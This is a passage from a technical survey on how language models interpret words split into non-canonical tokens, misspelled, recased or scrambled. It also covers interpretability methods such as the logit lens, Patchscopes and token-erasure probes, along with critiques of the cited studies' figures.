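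In the fourth task, which bears more directly on meaning, Llama had to choose the correct description of a piece of code from four options. Character tokens raised its accuracy from 68.6 to 82.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that direct access to spelling helps. That may not explain the gain, because working out what a program does seems to depend mostly on meaning, and the same model lost 22.4 points on ARC-Challenge with character tokens. Whatever the reason, Llama evidently didn't need the stored vectors for whole keywords and variable names to do this task.

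### Why base models write nonsense

Base models, which have not gone through instruction tuning, spell badly when given requests in character tokens, but their responses can still be relevant. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, at most 32 percent of the words these models wrote appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. When a user who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, the base model responded that it was glad the user enjoyed "haviin gauests at your hoome", which paraphrases the request instead of copying it.

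Zheng and colleagues conclude that base models interpret the content correctly but treat the split words as misspellings. A base model is trained to continue a text in the same style, so it continues an apparently misspelled text with more misspellings. Instruction tuning trains a model to respond fluently however the request is written.

When asked to repeat a word given in non-canonical tokens and correct any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 percent. When shown a real misspelling in canonical tokens alongside the correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens, and asked which was misspelled, the base model was right 48.2 percent of the time and the tuned one 55.8 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

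The second test shows that the models can hardly distinguish split words from misspelled ones. This doesn't quite show that they process split words as misspellings, because a model that detected no error in either would also score 50 percent. However, the base models' own misspellings make that explanation plausible.

To find out which part of instruction tuning produces fluent responses, Zheng and colleagues tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, in several ways. After normal tuning, 79 percent of the words in its responses were on the list of common words. The figure was 7 percent without the template that separates the request from the response, and 18 percent when they kept the template but filled it with the two halves of an ordinary response, so that the model never saw a request. The model apparently has to learn that a response is a separate turn with its own style.

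The base model's 90.8 percent is the most important of these numbers for the question of word meaning, because the model recovered most words without instruction tuning or a surrounding sentence. Instruction tuning mainly changed what the model wrote and had little effect on whether it could recognise the words.

### Differences between languages

English may be an easy case, because it dominates the training data and its common words usually have their own tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages with six tasks. The tests changed how the whole prompt was split into tokens, including the instruction and the answer options. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8 percent of its score when the text was split at random and 41.0 percent when it was split into characters. These losses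 are about twice those Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model, although the tasks differ. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4 and 16.1 percent, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9 and 20.9 percent.

These figures are relative losses in accuracy, so they also understate the damage, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On the multilingual version of ARC, Llama's accuracy falls by 41 percent, to roughly 42 percent, which leaves only a little over a third of its original margin over chance.

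Qwen's accuracy in English stayed close to its level with canonical tokenization however finely Ghosh and Jyothi split the text, but it fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. They attribute such differences partly to how much text in each language the model trained on, but other factors must also matter, because Gemma did badly in Dutch and Swedish, which are both well represented online. They also found that models tend to be more sensitive to further changes in languages whose canonical tokenization already breaks words into many pieces.

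Longer inputs might be harder wherever the token boundaries fall. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the ARC test using only tokenizations within 5 percent of the canonical length. They report that the accuracy gap largely persists, but their results support a weaker conclusion. For sequences up to 5 percent longer than the canonical one, average accuracy over 24 languages fell from 78.3 to 75.5 percent, a relative loss of 3.6 percent, and accuracy in English fell by only 0.1 points. When length could vary freely, the relative loss was 8.5 percent for Qwen, which has the same canonical average. Tokenizations with so few extra tokens may also leave most words intact, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of length and boundaries.

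In Bengali, the effect of splitting words into characters depends on the splits a model was trained on. Qwen's tokenizer has few Bengali tokens and normally splits the language almost into characters, while Gemma's has many more and produces larger pieces. When Ghosh and Jyothi switched to character tokens, Qwen's accuracy on ARC fell only from 57.7 to 53.0 percent, while Gemma's fell from 65.6 to 47.0 percent. This fits the idea that layers store associations between particular token sequences and words, because a model that had learned only a general rule for reading letters should depend less on the split.

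Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make Qwen more robust by fine-tuning it on English science questions in up to 30 tokenizations each. When the test text was split into characters, its average accuracy across languages rose from 66.0 to 69.2 percent. But repeating the same questions 30 times in canonical tokens raised it to 67.9 percent, so more than half of the gain came from the extra training rather than the varied tokenizations.

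### Judgements that follow the tokens

Token boundaries can influence a model's answers even when it answers most questions correctly. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B groups of five words in 12 European languages and asked which word was unlike the others. In one English group, GPT-4's tokenizer ends "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" with the token "ing", but ends "whimpering" with the token "pering". All five words have the same suffix, so a model unaffected by token boundaries would pick the differently split word about 20 percent of the time.

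When the fifth word ended in a different token from the others, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it 34 percent of the time and Llama picked it 26 percent. All three picked it close to 20 percent of the time when it ended in the same token as the others. The different token had an effect, but a much weaker one than an actual difference in suffix, which made the two GPT models pick the fifth word over 90 percent of the time.

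In Chinese, token boundaries also affected judgements of meaning. Chinese characters contain components called radicals, which often hint at the meaning, such as the "grass" radical in the characters for "tea" and "stem". Computers typically store a Chinese character as three bytes, and characters with the same radical often start with the same bytes and therefore the same token. Haslett asked the models to rate how similar two characters are in meaning, from 1 to 5. A shared first token raised the rating by about 0.3 points in GPT-4o and 0.7 in Llama, after adjusting for shared radicals and for how similarly the characters are used in text.

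This is compatible with the high scores that Zheng and colleagues found. Small distortions in how a model represents a word will rarely change its answer to a benchmark question, because one option is right. Haslett's word groups often have no right answer, so a slight influence can decide the choice. Haslett's result still means that a split word and a whole word are not fully interchangeable inside these models.

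### Changing the case

Recasing a word changes its string as well as its tokens, and the two forms may share no tokens, as with "SIGNATURE" and "signature". If models depended on the stored vectors of familiar tokens, text in capitals should be much harder for them to process.

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found that putting the entire input in capitals usually had little effect on test scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.6 percent in capitals on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, compared with 39.1 percent in normal case. On ARC-Challenge it scored 88.0 percent both times. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.6 to 28.1 percent on MMLU-Pro and rose from 72.7 to 75.2 percent on ARC. The ARC scores move in steps of about 0.85 points, which implies a test set of only 117 questions, so Llama's rise amounts to three questions. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, fell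 further, from 47.9 to 41.9 percent on ARC.

All-lowercase text and title case, with every word capitalised, also made little difference to most models. Alternating case, as in "wRiTe", is a harder test, but Dillitzer and colleagues applied it either to the correct answer alone or to everything except the correct answer. Both versions make the correct answer stand out, so a change in accuracy could come from this contrast as easily as from trouble reading the words. Their finding that capitals can improve performance has the same problem. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 29.6 to 44.4 percent when the correct answer was in capitals and everything else was in lower case, possibly because the capitals gave the answer away.

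Dillitzer and colleagues mainly studied attention, measuring the average attention weight on the answer across all layers and heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in alternating case raised its weight by 2.77 percentage points, and capitals raised it by 2.06 points. Unusual casing often produces more tokens, which could affect attention for reasons unrelated to case, so they repeated the measurement on sentences where the number of tokens stayed the same. Alternating case still added 2.35 points, but capitals added only 0.54. They state that the token IDs didn't change either, but this can't be literally true because "a" and "A" have different tokens.

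The layers respond to case even when the change doesn't split the text into more tokens. This and the stable accuracy for text in capitals suggest that a model can recover the word and still keep track of how it was written. Dillitzer and colleagues add that models trained to reason at length before they answer are almost immune to the effect. The accuracy figures can't support this, because the two reasoning models scored below 4 percent on MMLU-Pro in normal case, which is worse than guessing among its ten options. The test probably failed to capture their answers.

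Case matters more when a system has to match individual tokens. *To Case or Not to Case* (Lionis, Ju and colleagues, 2026) examines search models built on BERT that turn each text into a set of weights over the vocabulary and rank documents by how well their weights match the query's. A weight on "Apple" doesn't count as a match for "apple". Models built on the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capitals, scored 31.7 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 35.8 for models built on the version that lowercases everything. Lowercasing the text first raised the cased models' score to 35.5. The cased models often put weight on lower-case tokens when the input had capitals, so their layers had learned the connection, but apparently not consistently enough for exact matching.

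### Typos and scrambled letters

A misspelled word is harder for a model to recognise than a split one because some of the information that identifies it may be missing or wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that performance falls steadily as typos become more frequent, but the size of the drop varies widely by task. When Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another, their scores hardly changed at a typo rate of 10 percent. On school maths problems in several languages, their accuracy fell from around 40 percent to around 27 percent at a typo rate of 70 percent.

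One reason may be that the gist of two sentences is often enough to see how they relate, whereas a single misread word can ruin a calculation. The first task also has only three possible answers, so guessing limits how far the score can fall. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few typos substantially reduced reasoning performance. It also notes that most such studies use English, where typos add, drop, replace or swap letters. People who type Chinese or Japanese make other errors, such as mistakes in the phonetic spelling that the software converts into characters.

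A model could repair a misspelled word from its remaining letters or from the sentence around it. To separate the two, *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scrambled some of the inner letters of single-token words at least ten letters long, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. It then compared the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token with the hidden state of the original word in three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

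When a quarter of a word's inner letters were scrambled, its hidden state was almost identical to that of the original word by the final layer, but when all of them were scrambled, the cosine similarity between the two states reached only about 0.5. Removing the context made little difference in either case. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on word form, whereas people turn to context when a word is hard to recognise.

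That conclusion may depend on the choice of words. Few English words of ten or more letters share the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so the scrambled form usually identifies the word with little help from context. The measure is also indirect, because it compares hidden states rather than answers. Wang and colleagues defend it by showing that when the similarity falls, the model's predictions of the following text also move away from those for the original word. But heavier scrambling would probably lower the similarity and disturb the predictions even if the similarity did not measure meaning.

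Short words depend more on context. Scrambling the middle letters of "form", for example, can produce "from". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) examines such collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and reports that they are relatively rare and that context often makes the meaning clear. BERT, which can use the words before and after a given word, could tell the colliding words apart.

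The same study trained BERT models on scrambled text from the start, and they performed nearly as well as a model trained on clean text. Scrambling only the inner letters preserved most of the information, and longer training could make up for much of the difference. Rearranging all the letters caused a real loss. These results show that scrambled text contains enough information to learn from, but not how well a model trained only on clean text copes with it.

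The two studies are compatible if models identify a word mostly from its letters when those letters match only one word, and also use context when they match several.

### Invented and rare words

When a known word is misspelled, the model can try to recover the original. An invented word has no stored association to retrieve, so its meaning has to come from its parts or from the sentence. Very rare words are almost as difficult, and Haslett and Cai (2025) note in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that roughly half the words in any dataset occur only once in it.

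Haslett and Cai tested whether tokens could give hints about such words. They split words from 41 languages with the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each language, they compared pairs that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", with random pairs and with pairs that share a string of the same length, such as "baton" and "glutton". On average, pairs that share a token were closer in meaning than the other two kinds, as measured by word2vec and a similar method. The stored vector of a word piece could therefore contain a hint about the words it belongs to.

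The hint is often useless for a particular word, as "baton" and "bathe" suggest, and it can also mislead. The French word "lapin" ("rabbit") consists of the tokens "lap" and "in", two English words with unrelated meanings. In GPT-4's tokenizer, tokens are also uninformative for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, although GPT-4o's tokenizer is better. This comparison involves only the tokenizers, so it concerns what a model could learn from tokens, not what any model does with them.

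Experiments with invented words mostly test grammar. The classic format is the wug test, which asks for the plural or another form of a made-up word. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used 30 invented nouns per language, made by changing the first consonant of real ones. Each noun appeared in the same sentence, so the context couldn't help. Models were more accurate in languages with more speakers, and grammatical complexity predicted accuracy less well. This suggests that the amount of training text matters even for words that never occurred in it.

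*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested models on invented Spanish verbs whose stems change consonant in unusual ways, such as from "bus-" to "but-". The models received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third, and the study compared their output with that of 107 native speakers. None of the models generalised as people did, and a lack of spelling information can't easily explain this, because the models had access to characters.

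A model can add the right ending to an invented noun without representing anything about the noun's meaning, so neither experiment tests the recovery of meaning. Haslett's example "encodification" is more relevant. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into "enc", "od" and "ification". A reader can guess the meaning from "code", but no token contains that string. To find it, a model would have to know how its tokens are spelled and combine letters across their boundaries. Kaushal and Mahowald's letter probes suggest that token vectors provide some of the necessary spelling, but they do not show whether a model uses it to interpret a new word.

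### One score, several mechanisms

A model that reliably answers questions split into single letters must combine the letters in its layers, but it could do so in quite different ways. The layers might build a vector for the whole word at its last letter and then treat it much like the ordinary token, as Kaplan and colleagues propose. Alternatively, no single position might represent the word, and the position where the model produces its answer might gather information from many letters at once. Both processes could produce the same benchmark score. Errors are ambiguous too, because a base model can recognise a word and still respond with nonsense. Telling these possibilities apart requires examining the hidden states at the positions where the fragments end.

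## Decoding whole words from the hidden states of fragments

If the layers form a single vector for a split word, that vector should first appear at the last fragment, where attention can draw on all the others. Researchers saw signs of this in individual neurons before they could read a word from a hidden state. A neuron is one of the numbers a feed-forward layer computes in its larger middle space, and it "fires" when that number is high.

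### Neurons that respond to whole words

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced the idea of detokenization. They trained models with a different non-linear function in the feed-forward layers, which makes neurons easier to interpret, and looked at the texts that made neurons fire most strongly. Many early-layer neurons responded to the last token of a multi-token word or phrase. One fired on "ing" when it followed "Trend". Others responded to only one use of an ambiguous token. For example, three separate neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responded to it in English.

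The last layers contained neurons with the opposite role, which Elhage and colleagues call re-tokenization. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time. They describe these findings as very preliminary, and later added a warning that the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly show little about what else it responds to.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, ran into this problem in Pythia, a family of open models with an ordinary design. They chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security", and looked for neurons that fire on a phrase but not on either of its words in other combinations. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a much larger collection of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of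 unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron that responds to "prime factors" also responds to "International Coven".

A model can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues added the values of three neurons that all respond to "social security" but otherwise mostly respond to different things. The sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This method suits phrases because only one sequence of a given length can end at any position. The layer never has to represent two of them at once, so it can encode far more phrases than it has neurons.

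An inner lexicon could therefore exist even if researchers couldn't find a separate entry for each word. In Pythia, it couldn't start before the second layer, because the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token.

### Telling words from non-words

Kaplan and colleagues first asked whether hidden states differ between real words and gibberish. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, splits into two to four tokens. They made non-words by shuffling tokens between these words while keeping them in typical positions, so "ing" still tended to come last.

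At each layer, the nearest-neighbour probe stores the last-token hidden states of 80 percent of the words and non-words. For each remaining item, it finds the four closest stored vectors and predicts the label that most of them have. The probe does not transform the vectors, so it can succeed only if words and non-words already tend to lie in different regions.

Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13. The probe might have detected only that the tokens often occur together, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words. The early tokens of a word also often occur together, but accuracy on this test reached only 61 percent. They conclude that the probe responds to complete words.

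A shuffled sequence may resemble the start of a real word until its last token, which weakens the check. The probe's errors also suggest that it partly measures familiarity. It classified the rare word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and accepted "nonwith" and "quadruropic" as words. Even a perfect score would show only that the model distinguishes words from non-words, not that its hidden state identifies the particular word.

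### Comparing hidden states with the input table

The logit lens, a method from 2020, can identify particular words. In its usual form, it treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer and multiplies it by the output table:

$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The result is a probability for every token that could come *next*. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the *current* word, so they used the input table instead and looked for the token whose stored vector best matches the hidden state:

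$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{v}\; E[v]\cdot h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, about 32,000 for Llama2-7B. The method can find only words that have their own row, so Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia text and split them at random into two to five pieces. If "cats" is split into "ca" and "ts", they test whether the hidden state at "ts" matches the row for "cats" better than any other row.

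The rate of correct matches was high from layer 8 onwards and peaked at more than 80 percent around layer 15. For 93.2 percent of the words, the match was correct in at least one layer. Removing the 100 tokens before each word, which might have let the model guess the word from context, lowered the rates only slightly.

Misspelled words were harder to decode. Kaplan and colleagues changed, deleted or inserted letters, so that "development" might become "develoment" and reach the model as "de", "vel" and "oment". In the best layers, the hidden state at the last piece matched the stored vector of the correctly spelled word about 40 percent of the time. For 66 percent of the words, it matched in at least one layer.

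These matches are strong evidence that the layers combine fragments, because the row for "cats" was never part of the input and neither "ca" nor "ts" would normally lead to it. The matches also show that the stored vectors remain relevant, since the layers produce a vector resembling the one the table would have supplied for the whole word. This is presumably because later layers have learned to process such vectors. The resemblance may be loose, since the method requires only that no other row matches better.

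The rates at particular layers are harder to interpret. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the ordinary logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a separately trained conversion for each layer. A low matching rate at layer 4 could therefore mean that the word has not formed yet, or that it has formed but its representation doesn't yet resemble its row in the table. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the rate declines after layer 15 because the model shifts to predicting the next token.

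### Patching a vector into another prompt

Most long or rare words have no row to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method in which a language model itself acts as the decoder. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state of interest.
2. Convert the saved vector to another format if necessary.
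3. Run the same model, or another one, on a new prompt that contains a placeholder.
4. Replace the placeholder's hidden state at a chosen layer with the saved vector, and let the model continue writing.

The new prompt determines what the decoder extracts. To follow how a model processes the last token of "Alexander the Great", Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that elicits a description. With hidden states from the earliest layers, the decoder described Great Britain. With those from somewhat later layers, it described the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The hidden state seems to have first reflected common phrases with "Great", and to have represented the person only after incorporating information from the earlier words.

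Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". At the model's input, they replaced the stored token vector for X with the hidden state from the last fragment of a word such as "unhappiness". The model succeeded if it wrote out the whole word, which takes several tokens.

The method recovered 64 percent of words from hidden states in layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B, even though the model had never received these vectors as input during training. For 77.4 percent of the words, the hidden state from at least one layer worked.

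Recovery peaked much earlier here than with the input table, where the best layer was about 15. The two tests used different words, but the difference in decoders may also explain the gap. A vector inserted at the start must pass through every layer again, and a late hidden state that already points towards the next token may be a poor starting point. The results therefore can't show that a word is complete at any single layer.

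Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information that the patched vector didn't contain. If the decoder describes Alexander's conquests, the vector may have contained only his identity. Repeating a word is a safer test. The vector is all the decoder receives from the original text, so if the decoder repeats the word, the vector must at least distinguish it from others.

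But it could do so without representing a whole word. The hidden state at "appiness" might just contain a record of all three fragments, "un", "h" and "appiness", which the decoder could read off one by one to pass the test. Even if the record were incomplete, the decoder might guess "unhappiness", because few English words end that way. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the model can also repeat non-words from a single vector, since an inner lexicon would have no entry for them. They could also look for the record of fragments directly.

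### Searching for the fragments

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state. For each layer, one probe predicted the token at the same position, and others predicted the tokens one, two and three positions earlier. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text and tested them on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

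Feucht and colleagues had thought that the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might record "Star". Instead, the probes became much worse in the early layers at recovering both "Star" and "Wars" itself. Their project page says that this information becomes less recoverable at around layer 10. The same happened at the last token of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "intermittent". Other tokens showed no such sharp drop. The first and middle tokens of names also lost some information, but less, which is evidence against the idea that the probes had seen too few names in training.

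Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, and used it to search for the words in a model's inner lexicon. They first measure how much probability a probe loses between layers 1 and 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}(t+i) - P_i^{(9)}(t+i)$$

Here $P_i^{(\ell)}(t+i)$ is the probability that the probe for layer $\ell$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$, based on the hidden state at position $t$. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

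$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

$D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are sums of the losses $\delta(t,-1)$ and $\delta(t,-2)$ over the positions $t$ in the sequence. $D_{\text{in}}$ covers losses for tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ covers losses for tokens before it. The term $\delta(q,0)$ measures how much information about the last token is lost at its own position. The score rises when hidden states lose information about earlier tokens in the same sequence, and falls when they lose information about tokens before the sequence. For example, the tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the hidden state at "g" loses information about "Cal", the score of the full word rises and the score of "g" plus "ary" falls.

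An algorithm then scores every possible sequence in a document. It keeps the one with the highest score, then the next highest that doesn't overlap with it, and continues until the sequences cover the whole text. Feucht and colleagues collected the multi-token sequences that came up at least twice in 500 Wikipedia articles, about 1,800 for Llama 2 and about 900 for Llama 3.

The Llama 2 list contains many plausible entries, such as "intermittently", "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". It also contains "enn State", "0 Women" and "Sride". On another text collection, a row of 72 equals signs got one of the highest scores. Split words or names made up 44.9 percent of the Wikipedia sequences for Llama 2. For Llama 3 they made up 5 percent, and its list includes "by per capita income" and "age of the United Kingdom".

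Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's inner lexicon contains longer expressions because its tokenizer, with four times as many tokens as Llama 2's, already covers more words. They may be right, but their method may also work badly on Llama 3. They acknowledge that there is no independent list of a model's inner lexicon to check the results against.

The method also misses nearly all the words it should find. The Llama 2 list contains only 1.6 percent of the split words in the articles, partly because a sequence must come up twice and many words occur only once. Still, the list is almost no help in estimating the size of the lexicon.

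The erasure effect is more informative than the list. Llama2-7B can often write out all of a word's fragments from a hidden state in layers 5 to 7, yet those fragments become harder to recover with linear probes over the early layers. If both results hold for the same words, the vector probably identifies the word without containing a simple record of its fragments, and the layers that decode it supply the tokens, much as the re-tokenization neurons do when they write "stragglers". A lexicon would predict that the decoding layers contribute some of the information in this way.

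A probe's failure to find information in a hidden state doesn't prove that the information is gone. Feucht and colleagues trained each probe on all kinds of tokens, so it could miss fragments that the model encodes differently at the ends of words. A hidden state could also represent the whole word while still retaining its tokens in another form.

### How attention and feed-forward layers contribute

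For the last fragment to represent the whole word, it must first receive information from the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, the second fragment attended much more to the first than single-token words did to the token before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less to the preceding token than single-token words did. They conclude that the model gathers information from the fragments early and then mostly stops attending to them. However, attention weights show only where information comes from, not what the model copies.

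Kaplan and colleagues then applied the input-table version of the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward layer, before the model adds it to the residual stream. In the experiment with misspelled words, the correct word appeared in these outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. They report in their introduction that 85 percent of words appeared in these outputs, but give the figure as 70 percent when describing the experiment. They infer that the feed-forward layers store the inner lexicon. The timing fits that idea, but it would also fit if the layers composed a word from its fragments without retrieving a stored entry.

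A decoder can also find a word in a vector that the model never uses. To test whether the feed-forward outputs matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then set to zero every feed-forward output at "ing" that the lens decoded as "eating". This affected about 5 percent of the layers, or one or two out of 32. The share of words that the lens could recover from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

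Part of that drop follows from the design, because the same lens selected the outputs and measured the result. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment by looking at the model's answers. They split the names of countries into two tokens and asked the model for each country's capital.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as a single token | 95% |
| Name split into two tokens | 88% |
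| Split, with random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, with the outputs that decode as the country removed | 41% |

The comparison between 74 and 41 percent matters most because removing any feed-forward output can disrupt the recall of facts. It shows that the outputs the lens identifies contribute to the answer. A stricter control would also match the removed outputs by size and layer, since a large output from an early layer may matter more than a random one. The model still named 41 percent of the capitals correctly, so either it had other ways to identify the country or the lens missed some of the outputs that represent it.

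### Turning hidden states into new tokens

If a hidden state really represents a whole word, it should be possible to store it and use it as that word's token vector. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with split words that Patchscopes could recover. For each word, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer where recovery worked. They then converted it into the format of the input table with a linear map $T$, which they fitted using only tokens already in the vocabulary:

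$$T_{\ell,E} = \arg\min_{T}\sum_{t\in V}\big\lVert T\,h_\ell(t)-e_t\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad T^\top T = I$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ when token $t$ is the only input, and $e_t$ is its stored vector. The condition $T^\top T = I$ means the map can rotate or reflect vectors but can't stretch them. A second map of the same kind produced a row for the output table. Kaplan and colleagues then briefly trained two matrices that adjust all the new rows together and left the rest of the model unchanged.

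They compared these vectors with the average of the fragments' stored vectors, after the same kind of adjustment. The table shows how often Llama2-7B's top next-token prediction was correct. For new words, either the new token or the word's original first fragment counts as correct.

| Text | Original vocabulary | Averaged vectors | Vectors from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, new words | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
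| Wikipedia, all tokens | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Medical abstracts, new words | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Medical abstracts, all tokens | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia, new words | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| Arabic Wikipedia, all tokens | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The vectors from hidden states preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy, while the averages did much worse, especially in Arabic. As with the medical terms that Dobler and colleagues tested, the layers had computed something from the fragments that averaging the fragments' stored vectors doesn't provide. The map $T$ is unlikely to have added it, because the same map applies to every word from a given layer and Kaplan and colleagues fitted it without using the new words. The test leaves out every word that Patchscopes failed to recover.

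Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended the approach to 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same content in English, although the number of characters is similar. The researchers compared several ways of setting the new vectors, trained the input and output tables further, and then tested the models on topic classification and reading comprehension.

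Vectors from hidden states did best for most languages with non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 points, while averaging the fragments' stored vectors did best for languages that use the Latin alphabet. One plausible reason is that fragments in Latin script are often meaningful pieces of words, so their stored vectors contain some information about the word's meaning. In a script that the tokenizer covers poorly, a fragment may be only part of a character, and an average of such vectors contains little information about the word.

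Hidden states also did poorly for languages that the model doesn't officially support. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker hidden states, since the model wasn't explicitly trained on these languages. If so, the layers can supply a word's meaning only when the model has learned in training what the word's fragments mean.

Mehta and colleagues also found that the decoder could often recover parts of a word before the whole. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The decoder recovered "Lay" from the position of "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the last position in the fifth. They call this subword detokenization, and propose that models build words through intermediate pieces. Their method, FragMend, adds these pieces to the vocabulary along with whole words. With only 1,000 sequences of training text, it found two to three times as many new tokens as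 the version limited to whole words.

The evidence for intermediate pieces is less direct than the example suggests. Mehta and colleagues counted a piece as recovered if the decoder's output at any layer began with it. An output such as "Layer" would count as recovering "Lay", even though the hidden state might represent a guess at a longer word rather than the piece. When a piece such as "cat" occurred both as a word and inside "caterpillar", using the hidden state from the separate word gave a modest improvement. The same letters can thus produce different vectors in different words, which a lexicon of fixed pieces wouldn't predict.

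### Words that the decoder never recovers

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6 percent of words that Patchscopes never recovered may be missing from the inner lexicon. This is plausible for rare words, which their nearest-neighbour probe also tended to classify as gibberish. But decoding could also fail because the hidden state represents the word in a form that the first layers can't process, or because the model represents the word's meaning but doesn't follow the instruction to repeat it.

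Mehta and colleagues likely encountered a case of this when they applied FragMend to four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models generally allowed greater reductions in the number of tokens, but the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. They suspect that this model tended to start writing out its reasoning instead of repeating the word. If they are right, its lower figure reflects this tendency and not a smaller lexicon. Llama 3 and Yi also had higher recovery rates than Llama 2 in the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, which could similarly reflect a larger lexicon, a better decoder, or both.

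A model may also process a word correctly without representing it at any single position. Patchscopes transfers only one vector, but in normal use, later positions can draw on every fragment through attention, as they could in the repetition test by Zheng and colleagues. The decoder's failures are therefore a poor estimate of how many words a model can't process correctly. For example, an unfamiliar surname may have no entry in any lexicon, but the model can still copy it from its fragments and use the surrounding text to identify whom it refers to.

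## How much of the surface wording persists in deeper layers

Most common words have their own token, and a model could keep that token's identity in the residual stream to the end while adding meaning to it. Many accounts of transformers instead assume that early layers process wording and later layers replace it with meaning. Words split into several tokens seem to fit this assumption, since their fragments become harder to read from the hidden state as the whole word forms.

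### How much a word's identity explains

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much of a word's hidden states one fixed vector could account for. The models were BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer. The method collects a word's hidden states from different sentences in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and computes

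$$\mathrm{MEV}_\ell(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

This "maximum explainable variance" is the share of the variation in the word's hidden states in layer $\ell$ that lies along a single direction. One fixed vector could replace all of these hidden states if the share is 1, but any fixed vector would be a poor replacement if it is near 0.

The measure needs a correction because the hidden states of unrelated words also point in similar directions. In GPT-2's last layer, two randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of almost 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the value for random words, which left an average below 5 percent in every layer of all three models. Without the correction, the figure was about 30 percent in most layers of GPT-2.

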